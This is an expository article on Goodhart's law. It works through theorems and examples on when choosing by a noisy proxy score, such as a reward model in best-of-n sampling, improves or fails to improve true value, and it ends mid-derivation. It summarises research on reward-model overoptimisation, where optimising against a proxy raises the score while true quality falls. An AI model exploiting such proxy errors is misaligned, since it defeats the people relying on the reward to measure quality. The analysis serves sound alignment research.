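# Choosing by a Score Whose Error Grows with True Value

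## Choosing by a flawed score when the error does not depend on value

Selection by proxy means choosing among candidates by a measured score that stands in for a quality the chooser cannot see. In a common case, a language model writes several answers to one question, say sixteen. A reward model, a second network trained to predict which answer a person would prefer, scores each answer, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. This procedure is usually called best-of-n sampling, and OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* analyses it. Reward models make mistakes, so the top answer usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because it is overrated.

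A university that admits students by a standardized test and a funding body that ranks scientists by citations are in the same position. The usual warning is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which states that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. The law does not specify when this happens or how bad the result is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that both depend heavily on how common very large errors are.

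### The additive model

Write V for a candidate's true value, the thing the chooser cares about, and U for its score, or proxy. The error X is the score minus the true value, so that

U = V + X.

Every score fits this equation, because X is defined as U − V. The equation is informative only with an assumption about X. The standard assumption is that X is independent of V, so errors among excellent candidates follow the same distribution as errors among poor ones. Even then, a high score overstates the true value on average, because a candidate with a large U probably has a large X as well as a large V. Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* classifies this as regressional, one of its four kinds of proxy failure.

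The mathematics is easiest for threshold selection, in which the chooser discards every candidate whose score falls below a threshold t and picks at random among the rest. Raising t makes the selection stronger. Best-of-n behaves in much the same way, because taking the best of n candidates is roughly the same as drawing from the top 1/n of the distribution. As t rises, E[V | U > t], the expected true value of a candidate that clears the threshold, may grow without limit (unbounded gain), level off above the average of all candidates (a plateau), fall back to that average (no gain), or fall below it (harm).

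Which of these happens depends largely on tails. The tail of a distribution is the probability P(Z > z) that a quantity Z exceeds a high level z. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the usual definition, in which a tail is heavy if it falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(sz) · P(Z > z) goes to infinity for every positive s, and light otherwise. The normal distribution has a light tail. Fewer than one in a hundred of the values more than four standard deviations above its mean are more than five above. Power laws have heavy tails of the form P(Z > z) ≈ z^(−α), where a smaller tail index α makes extreme values more common. With α = 3, a value above 100 has a 97 per cent chance of also being above 101.

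### Normal value and normal error

Suppose that V and X are independent and both standard normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a candidate scores u. The two parts have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so each must on average supply half of it:

E[V | U = u] = u/2.

A candidate with a score of 4 has an expected true value of 2, and one with a score of 6 has an expected true value of 3. The score is twice the expected true value, but a higher score always means a higher expected true value. Raising the threshold therefore raises the average true value of the candidates kept. A threshold of 2 keeps about 8 per cent of candidates, with an average true value of 1.3. A threshold of 4 keeps about one in 430, with an average of 2.2, and a threshold of 6 keeps eleven in a million, with an average of 3.2.

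With unequal variances the split changes. For means of zero, the formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give is

E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

They interpret this as selection effort being split between value and noise in proportion to their variances. If the error has four times the variance of the true value, the slope is one fifth. Each one-point increase in score then raises expected true value by only a fifth of a point, but stronger selection still helps.

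As the threshold t rises, the score becomes less able to distinguish better candidates from worse among those who pass, because their scores bunch together just above t. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, show that the correlation between V and U among these candidates goes to zero. In the standard normal case it is about √2/t for large t, compared with 0.71 across all candidates. They call this benign Goodhart because the true value still rises with the threshold. A chooser who tested the score only by its correlation with true value among top scorers would wrongly conclude that it had stopped working.

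### Very light errors: unbounded gain

Kwa and colleagues extend the normal case to a much wider class of errors. Their Theorem 6 assumes that X and V are independent, that V has a finite mean and no upper bound, and that

P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞.

Under the last condition, the larger an error already is, the less likely it is to be at least one unit larger, and this probability approaches zero. Normal errors satisfy this condition. The conclusion is that E[V | U > t] goes to infinity, whatever the tail of V.

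The argument compares how likely candidates of different values are to clear a high threshold t. For any level c, a candidate worth less than c clears the threshold only with an error above t − c, while a candidate worth more than c + 1 can clear it with an error one unit smaller. If the error is standard normal and t − c is 6, an error above 5 is about 290 times as likely as an error above 6, and this ratio keeps growing as t rises. Candidates worth more than c + 1 may be scarce, but their share of the original pool is fixed, so the growing ratio eventually outweighs their scarcity. Hardly any survivors are then worth less than c, and those few are on average no worse than such candidates were before selection. The survivors' average value therefore eventually exceeds c. Since c could be any level, the average grows without limit as t rises.

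A light tail in the ordinary sense is not enough for this. Exponential errors are light-tailed, but the ratio in the condition stays at a fixed positive number because each further unit of error reduces the probability by the same factor. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied exponential error with a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected value of the survivors rises at first and then stays constant. If the error has a mean of 1, that constant is 0.58, compared with an average of 0.5 for all candidates. With the same error and a standard normal V, the expected value levels off at 1, although V has no upper limit.

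### Heavy errors: no gain

Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues covers the opposite situation. X and V are again independent and V has a finite mean. X must be subexponential, a slightly stronger property than having a heavy tail. It means that for two independent errors X₁ and X₂,

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) → 2 as x → ∞.

The 2 has a simple reading. When the sum of two such errors is very large, one of them is nearly always huge by itself, and there are two candidates for which one. Lognormal and power-law errors are subexponential. Finally, the tail of V must be lighter than that of X by a sufficient margin: for some p > 1,

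t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞.

Under these conditions E[V | U ≥ t] goes to E[V], the average of candidates nobody has selected.

Here a candidate with a very high score is most likely to have an ordinary value and a very large error. Suppose the error X satisfies P(X > x) = x^(−3) and the threshold is 50. A candidate with true value V = 2 needs an error of 48, while one with V = 0 needs 50, so the first is 13 per cent more likely to pass. At a threshold of 1,000, the same difference in value makes it only 0.6 per cent more likely to pass. As the threshold rises, the candidates that pass come to resemble a random sample of all candidates, except that their errors are very large.

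The proof must rule out every other way of reaching the threshold t. Kwa and colleagues do this by dividing the range of V into four regions, using a boundary h(t) that grows slowly with t. Between −h(t) and h(t), the tail of the error is so flat that selection leaves the distribution of V almost unchanged, and nearly all survivors come from this region. Values below −h(t) are already rare, and selection makes them rarer. Between h(t) and t − h(t), value and error would both have to be sizeable, which is unlikely when errors are subexponential. Above t − h(t), a candidate can reach the threshold with almost no help from error. Each such candidate adds roughly t to the total, so the tail of V must be lighter than the error's tail by more than a factor of t.

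For two power laws, the margin requires the tail index of V to exceed that of X by more than one. If the gap is positive but smaller than one, the error still has the heavier tail, but the rare candidates with V near t raise the average without limit as t grows.

In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an essay that preceded the paper, Thomas (2023) considers the case where true value V and error have the same heavy tail. By symmetry, the expected true value is still half the score, as in the normal case, but a top score is almost always nearly all value or nearly all error, with even odds. If V has the heavier tail by the required margin, the two quantities swap roles in Theorem 5, and the high score comes from true value.

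A simulation by Kwa and colleagues shows the same division in finite samples. They gave the true value a standard deviation of 2 and most of the error distributions a standard deviation of 1, so that score and true value had a correlation of about 0.9. They then selected the highest-scoring of n candidates, for n up to 65,536. With normal error, the winner's true value rose steadily with n. They also tried six combinations with heavy-tailed errors, either lognormal or Student-t. In five of these, the winner's true value rose, peaked at an n of roughly a hundred to a thousand, and then declined; in the sixth, the peak came much later. With Lévy-distributed error, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, selection never noticeably raised the true value. A high overall correlation is therefore weak evidence that a score will remain useful under strong selection.

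### What "catastrophic" means

Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for the outcome of Theorem 5, in which selection brings no gain in average value. While error and value are independent, the chance of clearing the threshold, P(X > t − v), never falls as v rises. Selection therefore favours better candidates, if only slightly, and E[V | U > t] cannot drop below E[V].

A reader of Thomas's essay objected to the word "catastrophic", arguing that ending up where one started is not very bad and that an AI company might take the theorem as proof that even the worst case does no harm. According to the reply, the word was meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a network that loses one skill completely while learning another, without becoming much worse than random at it. Another part of the defence was that the starting point may itself be bad,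 since a training method that leaves a model no better aligned than before has failed, and a very capable system acting at random could do great damage. The theorem leaves open how good or bad the unselected average is, but the reader's objection is fair as a description of the mathematics.

The term "strong Goodhart" can be misread in a similar way. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use it for a negative correlation between score and true value among the top scorers, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the regime as actively harmful because further optimisation lowers the expected goal. When the error is independent of true value, this decline takes the expected true value from an earlier peak back towards the average, but not below it.

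### Noise of constant size

In 2019 Garrabrant posted the question *How does gradient descent interact with Goodhart* on LessWrong. John Maxwell replied that if a proxy is the goal plus unrelated noise "roughly constant in magnitude", the best policy is still to maximise the proxy as hard as possible, because the highest scores tend to occur where noise and goal are both high. John Wentworth quoted this with approval in *Constructing Goodhart* and concluded that there is no Goodhart effect without much more substantive assumptions.

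Maxwell is right for normal error, and for any error light enough for Theorem 6. But if "constant in magnitude" means only that the spread is the same for every candidate, lognormal error is a counterexample, because hard maximisation then loses gains that milder selection would have kept. For the remark to hold, the phrase must also mean that no single error dwarfs all the others. Maxwell also warned that a machine-learning model's errors are probably larger on inputs unlike its training data, so the top scorers may be such inputs, ranked highly mainly because of noise.

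Experiments suggest that the independent, light-tailed model is incomplete. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model to supply the true score and optimised answers against smaller reward models trained on its labels. The true score first rose and then fell, which cannot happen when value and error are independent and normal. Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails in the reward models they examined, so they suspect that the error depends on the true value, though they acknowledge that better search might still find heavy tails. They also construct an unbiased score whose error is light-tailed at every true value but depends on that value, and show that this dependence is enough to eliminate the gain.

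Thomas gives a reason to expect the error to depend on value. Complicated, ambitious plans vary more in how much good they do, and they are also harder to evaluate, so the errors in judging them vary more too. Formal proofs may show the opposite pattern, since even a brilliant proof is easy to check. In both cases the spread of the error, σ(v), changes with the true value v, so neither theorem applies. This leaves open what strong selection yields in such cases, especially when the errors are largest among the most valuable candidates.

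## Finding out how the error's spread changes with true value

When selection is strong, a very high score may still indicate an excellent candidate if the excellent candidates have the largest errors, but it may indicate a poor one if the poor candidates do. A chooser therefore has to find out how the spread of the error varies with true value before predicting what selection will yield.

### Forms the dependence can take

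Many cases fit the equation

U = V + σ(V) · Z,

where Z is a random quantity, independent of V, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The function σ(v) is then the standard deviation of the error among candidates worth v. A constant σ gives back the additive model with independent error.

When σ rises with true value, better candidates are harder to judge. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) simulated best-of-n selection with σ(v) proportional to e^(v/√3) and true values spread evenly from −√3 to √3, so the best candidates have errors 7.4 times as wide as those of the worst. Changing the sign of the exponent makes σ fall with true value, which might describe a grader that recognises good answers reliably but marks nonsense erratically.

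The spread can also be largest in the middle, as in an examination where very strong and very weak students are easy to recognise. Kwa and colleagues use an extreme version, with an error of standard deviation 2 for true values between −1 and 1 and no error elsewhere. The spread can also grow with |V|, the distance of the true value from zero. This may be the case for forecasts of a company's result, since large profits and large losses are both harder to predict to the nearest million than a result near zero.

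When answers are either right or wrong, V has only two levels, so σ takes at most two values. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano and Ishibashi, 2026) treats best-of-n in this setting as a competition between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones.

Multiplicative error, U = V × M, looks like a different model but is a special case of the same equation. Subtracting V from both sides gives the error:

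X = U − V = V · (M − 1).

A candidate worth v has error v · (M − 1). If M is independent of V and has mean 1 and standard deviation s, then M − 1 has the same distribution at every v, so the error's standard deviation is σ(v) = s · |v|. With s = 0.2, the standard deviation is 2 for a candidate worth 10 and 20 for a candidate worth 100. Conversely, if σ(v) = s · v for positive v, then U = V · (1 + sZ), which is multiplicative error with M = 1 + sZ. If the mean of M differs from 1, the score also has a bias proportional to V.

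Constant and proportional error both fit the formula σ(v) = a · v^b, with b = 0 and b = 1 respectively. *Weighting Schemes*, a page from a course on how drugs move through the body, describes radioactive decay counts as having a variance proportional to the value, so b = 1/2. Concentrations measured by liquid chromatography more often have a standard deviation proportional to the value, so b = 1.

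In all these cases, only the width of the error distribution changes with true value. Sometimes the shape of its tail changes too, and then σ doesn't fully describe the error. Suppose that good candidates have normal errors with standard deviation 2, while poor candidates have Laplace errors (exponential in both directions) with standard deviation 1. Errors above 6 are 13 times as common among the good candidates. Errors above 10 are about equally common in both groups, and errors above 14 are about a thousand times as common among the poor ones, despite their smaller standard deviation. Gui and colleagues derive a general rule for right and wrong answers, in which the group with the heavier tail predominates among extreme scores. If the tails have the same shape, the group with the larger spread predominates, and the difference in value matters only if the spreads are also equal.

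### Estimating the exponent from paired measurements

To estimate σ(v), a chooser needs a sample of candidates that each have both a score and a slower, more careful measurement that can stand in for V. RDocumentation, for example, describes a data set in which inspectors measured the depth of defects in the Alaska pipeline by ultrasound in the field and laboratory staff then measured them again. For language models, a reward model can score answers to mathematics problems whose correct answers are known, and a program can then check them.

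The procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the candidates into groups by the careful measurement.
2. Subtract the careful measurement from each score to get the error.
3. Compute the standard deviation of the errors in each group around that group's own mean error.
4. Plot the logarithm of this standard deviation against the logarithm of the group's value, and fit a straight line.

If σ(v) = a · v^b, then log σ(v) = log a + b · log v, so the slope of a line fitted to log σ(v) against log v estimates b. The invented data below have four groups of four candidates.

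| Careful measurement | Scores | Mean error | Spread of error | Spread ÷ value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8, 9, 11, 12 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 17, 18, 21, 24 | 0 | 3.2 | 0.16 |
| 40 | 32, 36, 45, 47 | 0 | 7.2 | 0.18 |
| 80 | 68, 75, 89, 100 | 3 | 14.3 | 0.18 |

The value rises eightfold from the top row to the bottom, and the spread rises nearly eightfold. The fitted slope is 1.01, which indicates that the spread grows in proportion to the value. The mean error of 3 in the last group is a bias, and step 3 keeps it out of the estimate of spread.

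Sixteen candidates are too few for a firm conclusion. If the errors are normal, the slope has a standard error of about 0.3, small enough to reject constant error but not b = 1/2. With a hundred candidates in each group, the standard error would be about 0.05.

The slope can also mislead when the spread rises and then falls, because it can be near zero, just as it is when the error is constant. Plotting the errors before fitting a line helps to catch this. NIST, the US standards institute, does so in a handbook example on line spacings, plotting measured minus true spacing against true spacing. When V can be zero or negative, a plot of spread against value has to replace the regression, because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm.

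Errors in the careful measurement flatten the line. Suppose the true relation is σ(v) = 0.18v and the careful measurement has an independent error with standard deviation 3. This error adds little to the spread at a value of 80 but nearly doubles it at 10, so the slope on a log-log plot drops from 1 to about 0.7.

The standard deviation also doesn't measure the shape of the tails. A simple way to check the shape is to divide the distance from the median to the 99th percentile by the distance from the median to the 75th, within each group. This ratio is 3.4 for a normal error and 5.6 for a Laplace error, whatever the spread. If the ratio changes from group to group, the shape of the error's distribution is changing too.

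Grouping the observations discards some information. Statistical software can instead fit a formula for the spread to the individual observations. The University of Virginia Library's *modeling non constant variance* shows how to do this in the programming language R, using a regression function that lets the user choose a variance function.

### Grouping by score instead of true value

If the candidates are sorted by score, the spread of errors at each score is the chooser's remaining uncertainty about the true value V, not the error's spread at a given true value. Among candidates with the same score u, the error is u − V, so errors differ only because true values differ. Their spread therefore depends on the mix of candidates as well as on the score's accuracy.

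Suppose that 99 per cent of candidates are worth 0 and 1 per cent are worth 10, and that every candidate has a normal error with standard deviation σ = 2. Among candidates who score 3, almost all are worth 0, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.08. At a score of 6.8, half are worth 0 and half are worth 10, so the standard deviation is 5. At a score of 10, it is 0.2. Grouping candidates by score would therefore make the error's spread appear to grow sixtyfold and then shrink, although σ is the same for everyone.

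Grouping by score is still useful because it shows how good the candidates with a given score are on average. Gui and colleagues estimate this average for each rank in the score order, and for a fixed pool of candidates it is enough to predict the result of best-of-n. But a changed pool requires a new estimate. If the share of candidates worth 10 rises from 1 to 10 per cent, their share among candidates scoring 6.8 rises from half to 92 per cent, while σ stays at 2. Predictions for a different pool, or for scores higher than any in the sample, require σ(v).

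### Why the overall distribution of errors is not enough

The theorems for independent error depend on whether the error's tail is light or heavy, so a chooser might pool all the errors and examine the tail of the whole collection. When the spread varies with true value, the pooled tail is a mixture:

P(X > x) = E[ P(Z > x / σ(V) | V) ].

A mixture of normal errors can have a heavy tail, even though each normal distribution in it has a light one. Suppose true values follow a power law with P(V > v) = v^(−3) for v above 1, and a candidate worth v has a normal error with standard deviation v. Over all candidates, the error then has a power-law tail with index 3, and about eight errors in ten thousand exceed 10. If the errors followed a single normal distribution with the same overall standard deviation, about four in a billion would exceed 10.

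In this example, over 99 per cent of the errors above 10 belong to candidates worth more than 3, who make up less than 4 per cent of the pool. Reassigning the same spreads so that the least valuable candidates get the widest would leave the overall distribution of errors exactly the same, but the huge errors would belong to the worst candidates. Assigning the spreads at random would also leave the distribution unchanged, and the huge errors would fall mostly on ordinary candidates.

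Gui and colleagues simulated two versions of the error, one whose spread σ rises with true value and one whose spread falls. The true values are symmetric around zero, so both versions have the same overall error distribution. They ran each version at six levels of correlation between score and true value. With the rising spread, choosing from 512 candidates, the most they tried, gave the best result at all six levels. With the falling spread, the result got worse beyond some smaller number of candidates at four of the six levels, and in one case the winner became worse than a random pick.

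If the errors have a light tail overall, they also have light tails within every sizeable group of candidates, because heavy tails in any such group would show up in the total. But σ can still rise or fall with true value, as it does in both of these simulations.

Kwa and colleagues' tests of reward models have the same limitation, and they also examined only the scores, not the errors. They had two reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha, score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Starling also scored 16,000 shorter sequences written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on Llama's text both looked approximately normal.

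Starling's scores on random text were harder to classify. One outlier suggested a heavy tail. The researchers also applied the Hill estimator, which estimates 1/α for a power-law tail with index α by averaging the logarithms of the ratios between the largest values and a threshold just below them. It gave about 0.20 for the highest scores, or a tail index of 5, but fluctuated at lower ones. They considered light tails more likely for Starling, since Llama's output is a more realistic starting point than random tokens. A separate search for token sequences with unusually high scores reached only 2.24, compared with a base level of 0.33.

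Kwa and colleagues take light-tailed scores as strong evidence of light-tailed errors. The inference could fail if heavy-tailed values and errors cancelled each other out, which they consider unusual. But none of the tested sequences came with a true value, so the tests provide no information about σ(v).

They could also have missed rare errors. If one sequence in a million had a huge error, a sample of 30,000 would have a 3 per cent chance of including one. Gui and colleagues prove that when true values have fixed limits and the error is independent of them, any share of power-law errors, however small, eventually returns the selected candidates to the average of unselected ones. Testing a finite pool therefore cannot rule out a later decline.

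Some methods still use only the scores. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) applies the Hill estimator to the scores of each prompt's answers to decide how cautiously to select. Gui and colleagues tested whether a simpler measure, the spread of the highest scores, could predict where comparing fewer answers would improve the result. Across 13 reward models and five tasks, it reached 0.36 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, with a margin of error that includes guessing. Two measures that require knowing which answers are correct scored higher. One, based on whether the top-scoring answers were correct, reached 0.98, and the other, the reward model's accuracy at ranking answers, reached 0.97.

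### Where the extreme errors come from

A group's standard deviation mostly reflects its ordinary errors, but strong selection depends on extreme ones. Einmahl, de Haan and Zhou (2016), in *Statistics of heteroscedastic extremes*, developed a way to study the extremes directly. They applied it to the stock market to study whether crises have become more frequent or more severe. They let the distribution of returns change over time and compared each period's tail with a common one. The ratio of the two tails is called the scedasis function.

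Bobbia, Dombry and Varron (2020), in *Extreme quantile regression in a proportional tail framework*, replaced time with any observed characteristic. With true value as that characteristic and the score's error as the outcome, the function is

c(v) = lim P(X > x | V = v) / P(X > x) as x → ∞.

If c(v) = 3, candidates worth v produce extreme errors three times as often as candidates in general. If c(v) = 1 everywhere, extreme errors are equally common at all true values.

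The estimate of c at v is the share of the sample's k largest errors that comes from candidates worth about v, divided by the share of all candidates worth about v. If the best tenth of 10,000 candidates accounts for 60 of the 200 largest errors, the estimate for that tenth is 30 per cent divided by 10 per cent, or 3. *Statistics of heteroscedastic extremes* (Zhou, 2016) explains that the number of extremes in each place gives the scedasis function, while their sizes give the tail index.

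For power-law errors, c(v) is proportional to σ(v)^α, so with α = 3 a group whose errors are twice as wide produces eight times as many extremes. *Statistics for Heteroscedastic Time Series Extremes* (Bücher and Jennessen, 2022) works out an example with α = 1, where c equals σ. It also extends the method to observations that depend on one another. The extension matters for language models because several answers to one question may share a flaw. When observations are dependent, the estimate of c still centres on the right value, but its margin of error changes.

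The method assumes that the tail has the same index at every true value and differs only in scale. *Generalized Linear Models for Extremes* (2026) makes the same assumption, for the practical reason that the index is the hardest feature of a tail to estimate. Normal errors with unequal spreads violate it. An error above 6 is over a million times as likely when the standard deviation is 2 as when it is 1, and the ratio keeps growing as the threshold rises, so c has no useful limit. A chooser can check for this by repeating the count with fewer, larger errors. The assumption is plausible if the shares stay about the same, but if one group comes to account for nearly all of the errors counted, the errors have light tails or tails of different shapes.

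### How few observations there are

Even large samples contain few extremes. In a presentation of the method, Einmahl, de Haan and Zhou (2013) analysed 5,043 daily returns of the S&P 500 share index from 1988 to 2007, using only the 130 most extreme. That was enough to show that extreme days were more common in some periods than in others, and they found the returns consistent with a constant tail index. They rejected a constant index for 1993 to 2012, which includes the 2008 financial crisis.

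Changes in tail shape are especially easy to miss. In simulated samples of 5,000 observations, their test detected a change of scale in all 100 samples. When the tail index fell from about 1.4 to 0.8 over the sample, the test for a constant index detected the change in only 50 of 100.

Candidates of exceptional value are even rarer. If true value is standard normal, a sample of 10,000 contains about 13 candidates worth more than 3 and probably none worth more than 4. Remeasuring only the high scorers yields more of the best candidates, but it distorts the estimate, because a mediocre candidate gets into such a sample only if its error is large and positive. A chooser can avoid this distortion and still remeasure high scorers more often by giving low scorers some chance of inclusion and weighting each candidate in the analysis by the inverse of its chance.

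Above the highest value measured in the sample, σ(v) has to be extrapolated from the fitted line. If the slope has a standard error of 0.3, the predicted spread at ten times that value could easily be double or half the true spread, even if the line stays straight that far.

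## Normally distributed error that spreads as value rises

A chooser who has estimated σ(v) can then predict what strong selection will yield. The simplest case to work out is an error that is normally distributed at every true value, with a spread that grows as the value rises. Strong selection then finds the best candidates, often more efficiently than if the spread were constant, but their scores can be many times their true value.

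### How a wide spread gets a candidate past the threshold

A wide error helps a candidate pass a high threshold, whatever the candidate's true value. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) models hiring and college admission with two groups whose true quality has the same normal distribution, but the evaluator judges one group less precisely. If the evaluator selects fewer than half of all candidates by score alone, the less precisely judged group gets more than its share of places.

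Suppose that quality is standard normal and that the errors have standard deviation 1 in one group and 3 in the other. Candidates in the second group are 44 times as likely to score above 4, but those who do average only 0.6 in quality, compared with 2.2 in the first group. Because the spread is unrelated to quality here, favouring the second group lowers the quality of the selection. Emelianov and colleagues prove that selecting both groups at equal rates raises it. If the spread rises with true value, however, the candidates with the widest errors are also the best ones, and the chooser benefits because they are more likely to pass the threshold.

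The size of this advantage follows from the formula for the normal distribution. A candidate worth v clears the threshold t if its error exceeds t − v. Apart from a factor that changes much more slowly, the probability of this is proportional to

exp(−(t − v)² / 2σ(v)²).

Multiplying out the square gives an exponent with three terms:

−t² / 2σ(v)² + t·v / σ(v)² − v² / 2σ(v)².

The t² term depends on the candidate only through its spread. The true value first appears directly in the next term, which grows in proportion to t. At a high threshold, a difference in spread therefore outweighs a difference in value. If all candidates have the same spread, the t² term is the same for all of them, and the t term favours the more valuable ones, as with independent normal error.

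The calculation below compares a candidate worth 1 with a candidate worth 0. The table shows the better candidate's chance of passing divided by the other's.

| Threshold | Spread of 1 for both | Spread of 0.5 + v |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 8,000 |
| 3 | 17 | 92 million |
| 4 | 43 | 4 × 10¹³ |
| 6 | 290 | 2 × 10²⁹ |

With a constant spread and a threshold of 3, the better candidate needs an error of at least two standard deviations to reach the threshold, and the worse one needs at least three. Their chances are 2.3 per cent and 0.13 per cent. With a spread of 0.5 + v, where v is the true value, the better candidate has a standard deviation of 1.5 and needs an error of at least 1.33 standard deviations, which happens 9 per cent of the time. The worse one has a standard deviation of 0.5 and needs at least six, which happens about once in a billion times.

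Most of the difference comes from the spread. At a threshold of 3, widening the worse candidate's spread from 0.5 to 1.5 would make it 23 million times as likely to pass. Then raising its value from 0 to 1 would multiply its chance by a further factor of only 4. The table also shows that the logarithm of the ratio grows roughly with t when the spread is constant and with t² when the spread grows with value. Doubling the threshold from 3 to 6 therefore roughly squares the ratio in the first case and raises it to nearly the fourth power in the second.

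Such large ratios can make up for the scarcity of good candidates. Suppose that one candidate in a million is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. With a constant spread, a threshold of 3 leaves about one good candidate among 59,000 survivors. To make half the survivors good, the chooser would have to raise the threshold to about 14, and no realistic pool would contain a candidate with a score that high. With a spread of 0.5 + v, about 99 per cent of the survivors are good at a threshold of 3.

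The figure of 92 million assumes that the errors of worthless candidates remain normal out to six standard deviations, which is true of few real measurements. If clerical mistakes gave one in a million worthless candidates a score above 3, the ratio would fall to about 90,000. If they did so for one in a thousand, the ratio would be about 90, still more than five times the ratio for constant spread. If such mistakes also had a heavy tail and were equally common at every true value, the gain would eventually disappear, as it does with independent error.

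Error and value can also depend on each other without any change in spread. Majka and El-Mhamdi analysed a true value and an error that are jointly normal, so that better candidates may have higher or lower errors on average, but not wider ones. Let the true value have variance a, the error a smaller variance b, and the two a covariance c. For a high threshold t, they show that

E[V | U > t] ≈ t · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

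With a = 4 and b = 1, the expected true value is about 0.8t when the covariance is zero, 0.71t when it is 1, and t when it is −1. Stronger selection raises the expected true value in all three cases. The term in t² is the same for every candidate because the errors are equally wide.

### The limit when true values are bounded

Gui and colleagues turn the comparison of t² with t into a general theorem, their Proposition 3.4, which they call "scale beats shift". It makes four assumptions:

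- True values lie between a lowest and a highest possible value.
- Among candidates worth v, the error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ(v).
- The function σ is continuous, and it is positive for all candidates except perhaps a set of probability zero.
- The spread is widest at a single value v*, and the pool contains candidates at or arbitrarily close to v*.

As the score u goes to infinity, E[V | U = u] approaches v*. The expected true value of the highest-scoring of n candidates also approaches v* as n grows. If the spread rises with value throughout, v* is the highest possible value, so selection converges on the best candidates. If the spread is widest among poor candidates, selection converges on them instead.

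The proof begins with a fact about normal distributions. The density of an error of size x is proportional to

(1/σ) · exp(−x² / 2σ²),

and this increases with σ as long as σ is smaller than x. Once a score is so high that it requires an error larger than every available spread, a wider distribution always makes that error more likely.

Next, the proof compares candidates whose spread is close to the maximum with all those whose spread is clearly smaller. Take σ(v) = 0.5 + v again, with true values from 0 to 1. Candidates worth less than 0.8 have spreads below 1.3, and candidates worth more than 0.9 have spreads above 1.4. To be safe, give the lower group every advantage by treating all its members as worth 1 and all members of the upper group as worth 0. The ratio of the lower group's density at a score s to the upper group's is then at most

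exp(−0.041s² + 0.59s − 0.22).

The s² term is negative, so for large s it outweighs the s term, which contains the whole advantage given to the lower group. At a score of 30, the ratio is at most five in a billion. Below a score of about 14, the bound is too loose to be useful because the assumed advantage is too large.

The general proof does the same with any two levels just below the maximum spread. So nearly all candidates with very high scores have a spread close to the maximum. Since σ is continuous and has only one maximum, their true values must also be close to v*. The result carries over to best-of-n because normal errors have no upper limit, so the winning score goes to infinity as n grows.

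This argument is an example of Laplace's method. Barbe's *Approximation of Integrals over asymptotic sets* explains that an integral of exp(−λ·I(v)) with a large λ can be approximated from the behaviour of I around its minimum. Here λ is t² and I(v) is 1/(2σ(v)²), which is smallest where the spread is largest.

The proposition still holds if the spread falls among poor candidates and rises among good ones, as long as it is widest at the highest true value. If several values share the widest spread, their terms in t² are equal, and the term in t is largest at the highest of those values. The distribution of true values doesn't affect the limit, as long as there are candidates near v*, but it does affect how strong selection must be to get close to that limit.

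To see how quickly selection approaches the limit, suppose that true values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the error has a constant standard deviation of 1, candidates scoring above 3 have an average true value of 0.70, and those scoring above 6 have an average of 0.82. If the standard deviation is 0.5 + v, where v is the true value, the averages are 0.83 and 0.93. More candidates also score above 3 in this second case, 2.1 per cent compared with 0.8 per cent when the standard deviation is constant.

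Gui and colleagues show that when true values are evenly distributed and the error has a constant spread σ, the expected true value at a very high score u falls short of the maximum by about σ²/u. If the spread rises with true value, the same kind of calculation gives a shortfall of about σ³/(σ′·u²), where σ and its slope σ′ are both evaluated at the highest true value. At such scores, doubling the score therefore roughly halves the shortfall if the spread is constant and quarters it if the spread is rising.

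In Gui and colleagues' simulations with a rising spread, comparing all 512 candidates always gave the best result. This agrees with the proposition, but it shows only that the trend was still upward at 512, not how many candidates a chooser needs in practice.

Yano and Ishibashi assume that the scores of correct and incorrect answers are each normally distributed, with different means and standard deviations. If the scores of correct answers have the wider spread, the probability that the top-scoring answer is correct goes to 1 as the number of answers grows, even when incorrect answers score higher on average.

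Suppose correct answers have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, while incorrect answers have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. An incorrect answer is more likely than a correct one to score above 1. The two are equally likely to score above 2, but a correct answer is 17 times as likely to score above 4 and 4,700 times as likely to score above 6. Mild selection by this score would lower accuracy, so someone who tested only mild selection might discard a score that works well under strong selection. Yano and Ishibashi call this pattern "delayed improvement", because accuracy falls when a second answer is added and recovers only when there are many answers to choose from.

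### True values without an upper limit

Proposition 3.4 doesn't apply when true values are unbounded and the spread keeps rising, because the spread then has no maximum. The comparison of t² with t still works, and the following example shows what it implies. Let V be standard normal and let

σ(v) = e^v.

The error's standard deviation is 1 for a candidate worth 0, about 7 for one worth 2, and about 55 for one worth 4. These figures are again worked calculations.

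Over all candidates, the error has a heavy tail. It exceeds x whenever V is above log x and the standard normal factor Z is above 1, so the probability of an error above x is at least about 16 per cent of P(V > log x), which falls more slowly than any exponential. The error is subexponential, and its tail is far heavier than the normal tail of V. If the error were independent of V, it would meet the conditions of Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues, and strong selection would bring no gain.

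But the error is not independent of V, and the outcome is quite different. By Bayes' rule, the density of V among candidates who score u is proportional to

exp(−v²/2) · e^(−v) · exp(−(u − v)² · e^(−2v) / 2).

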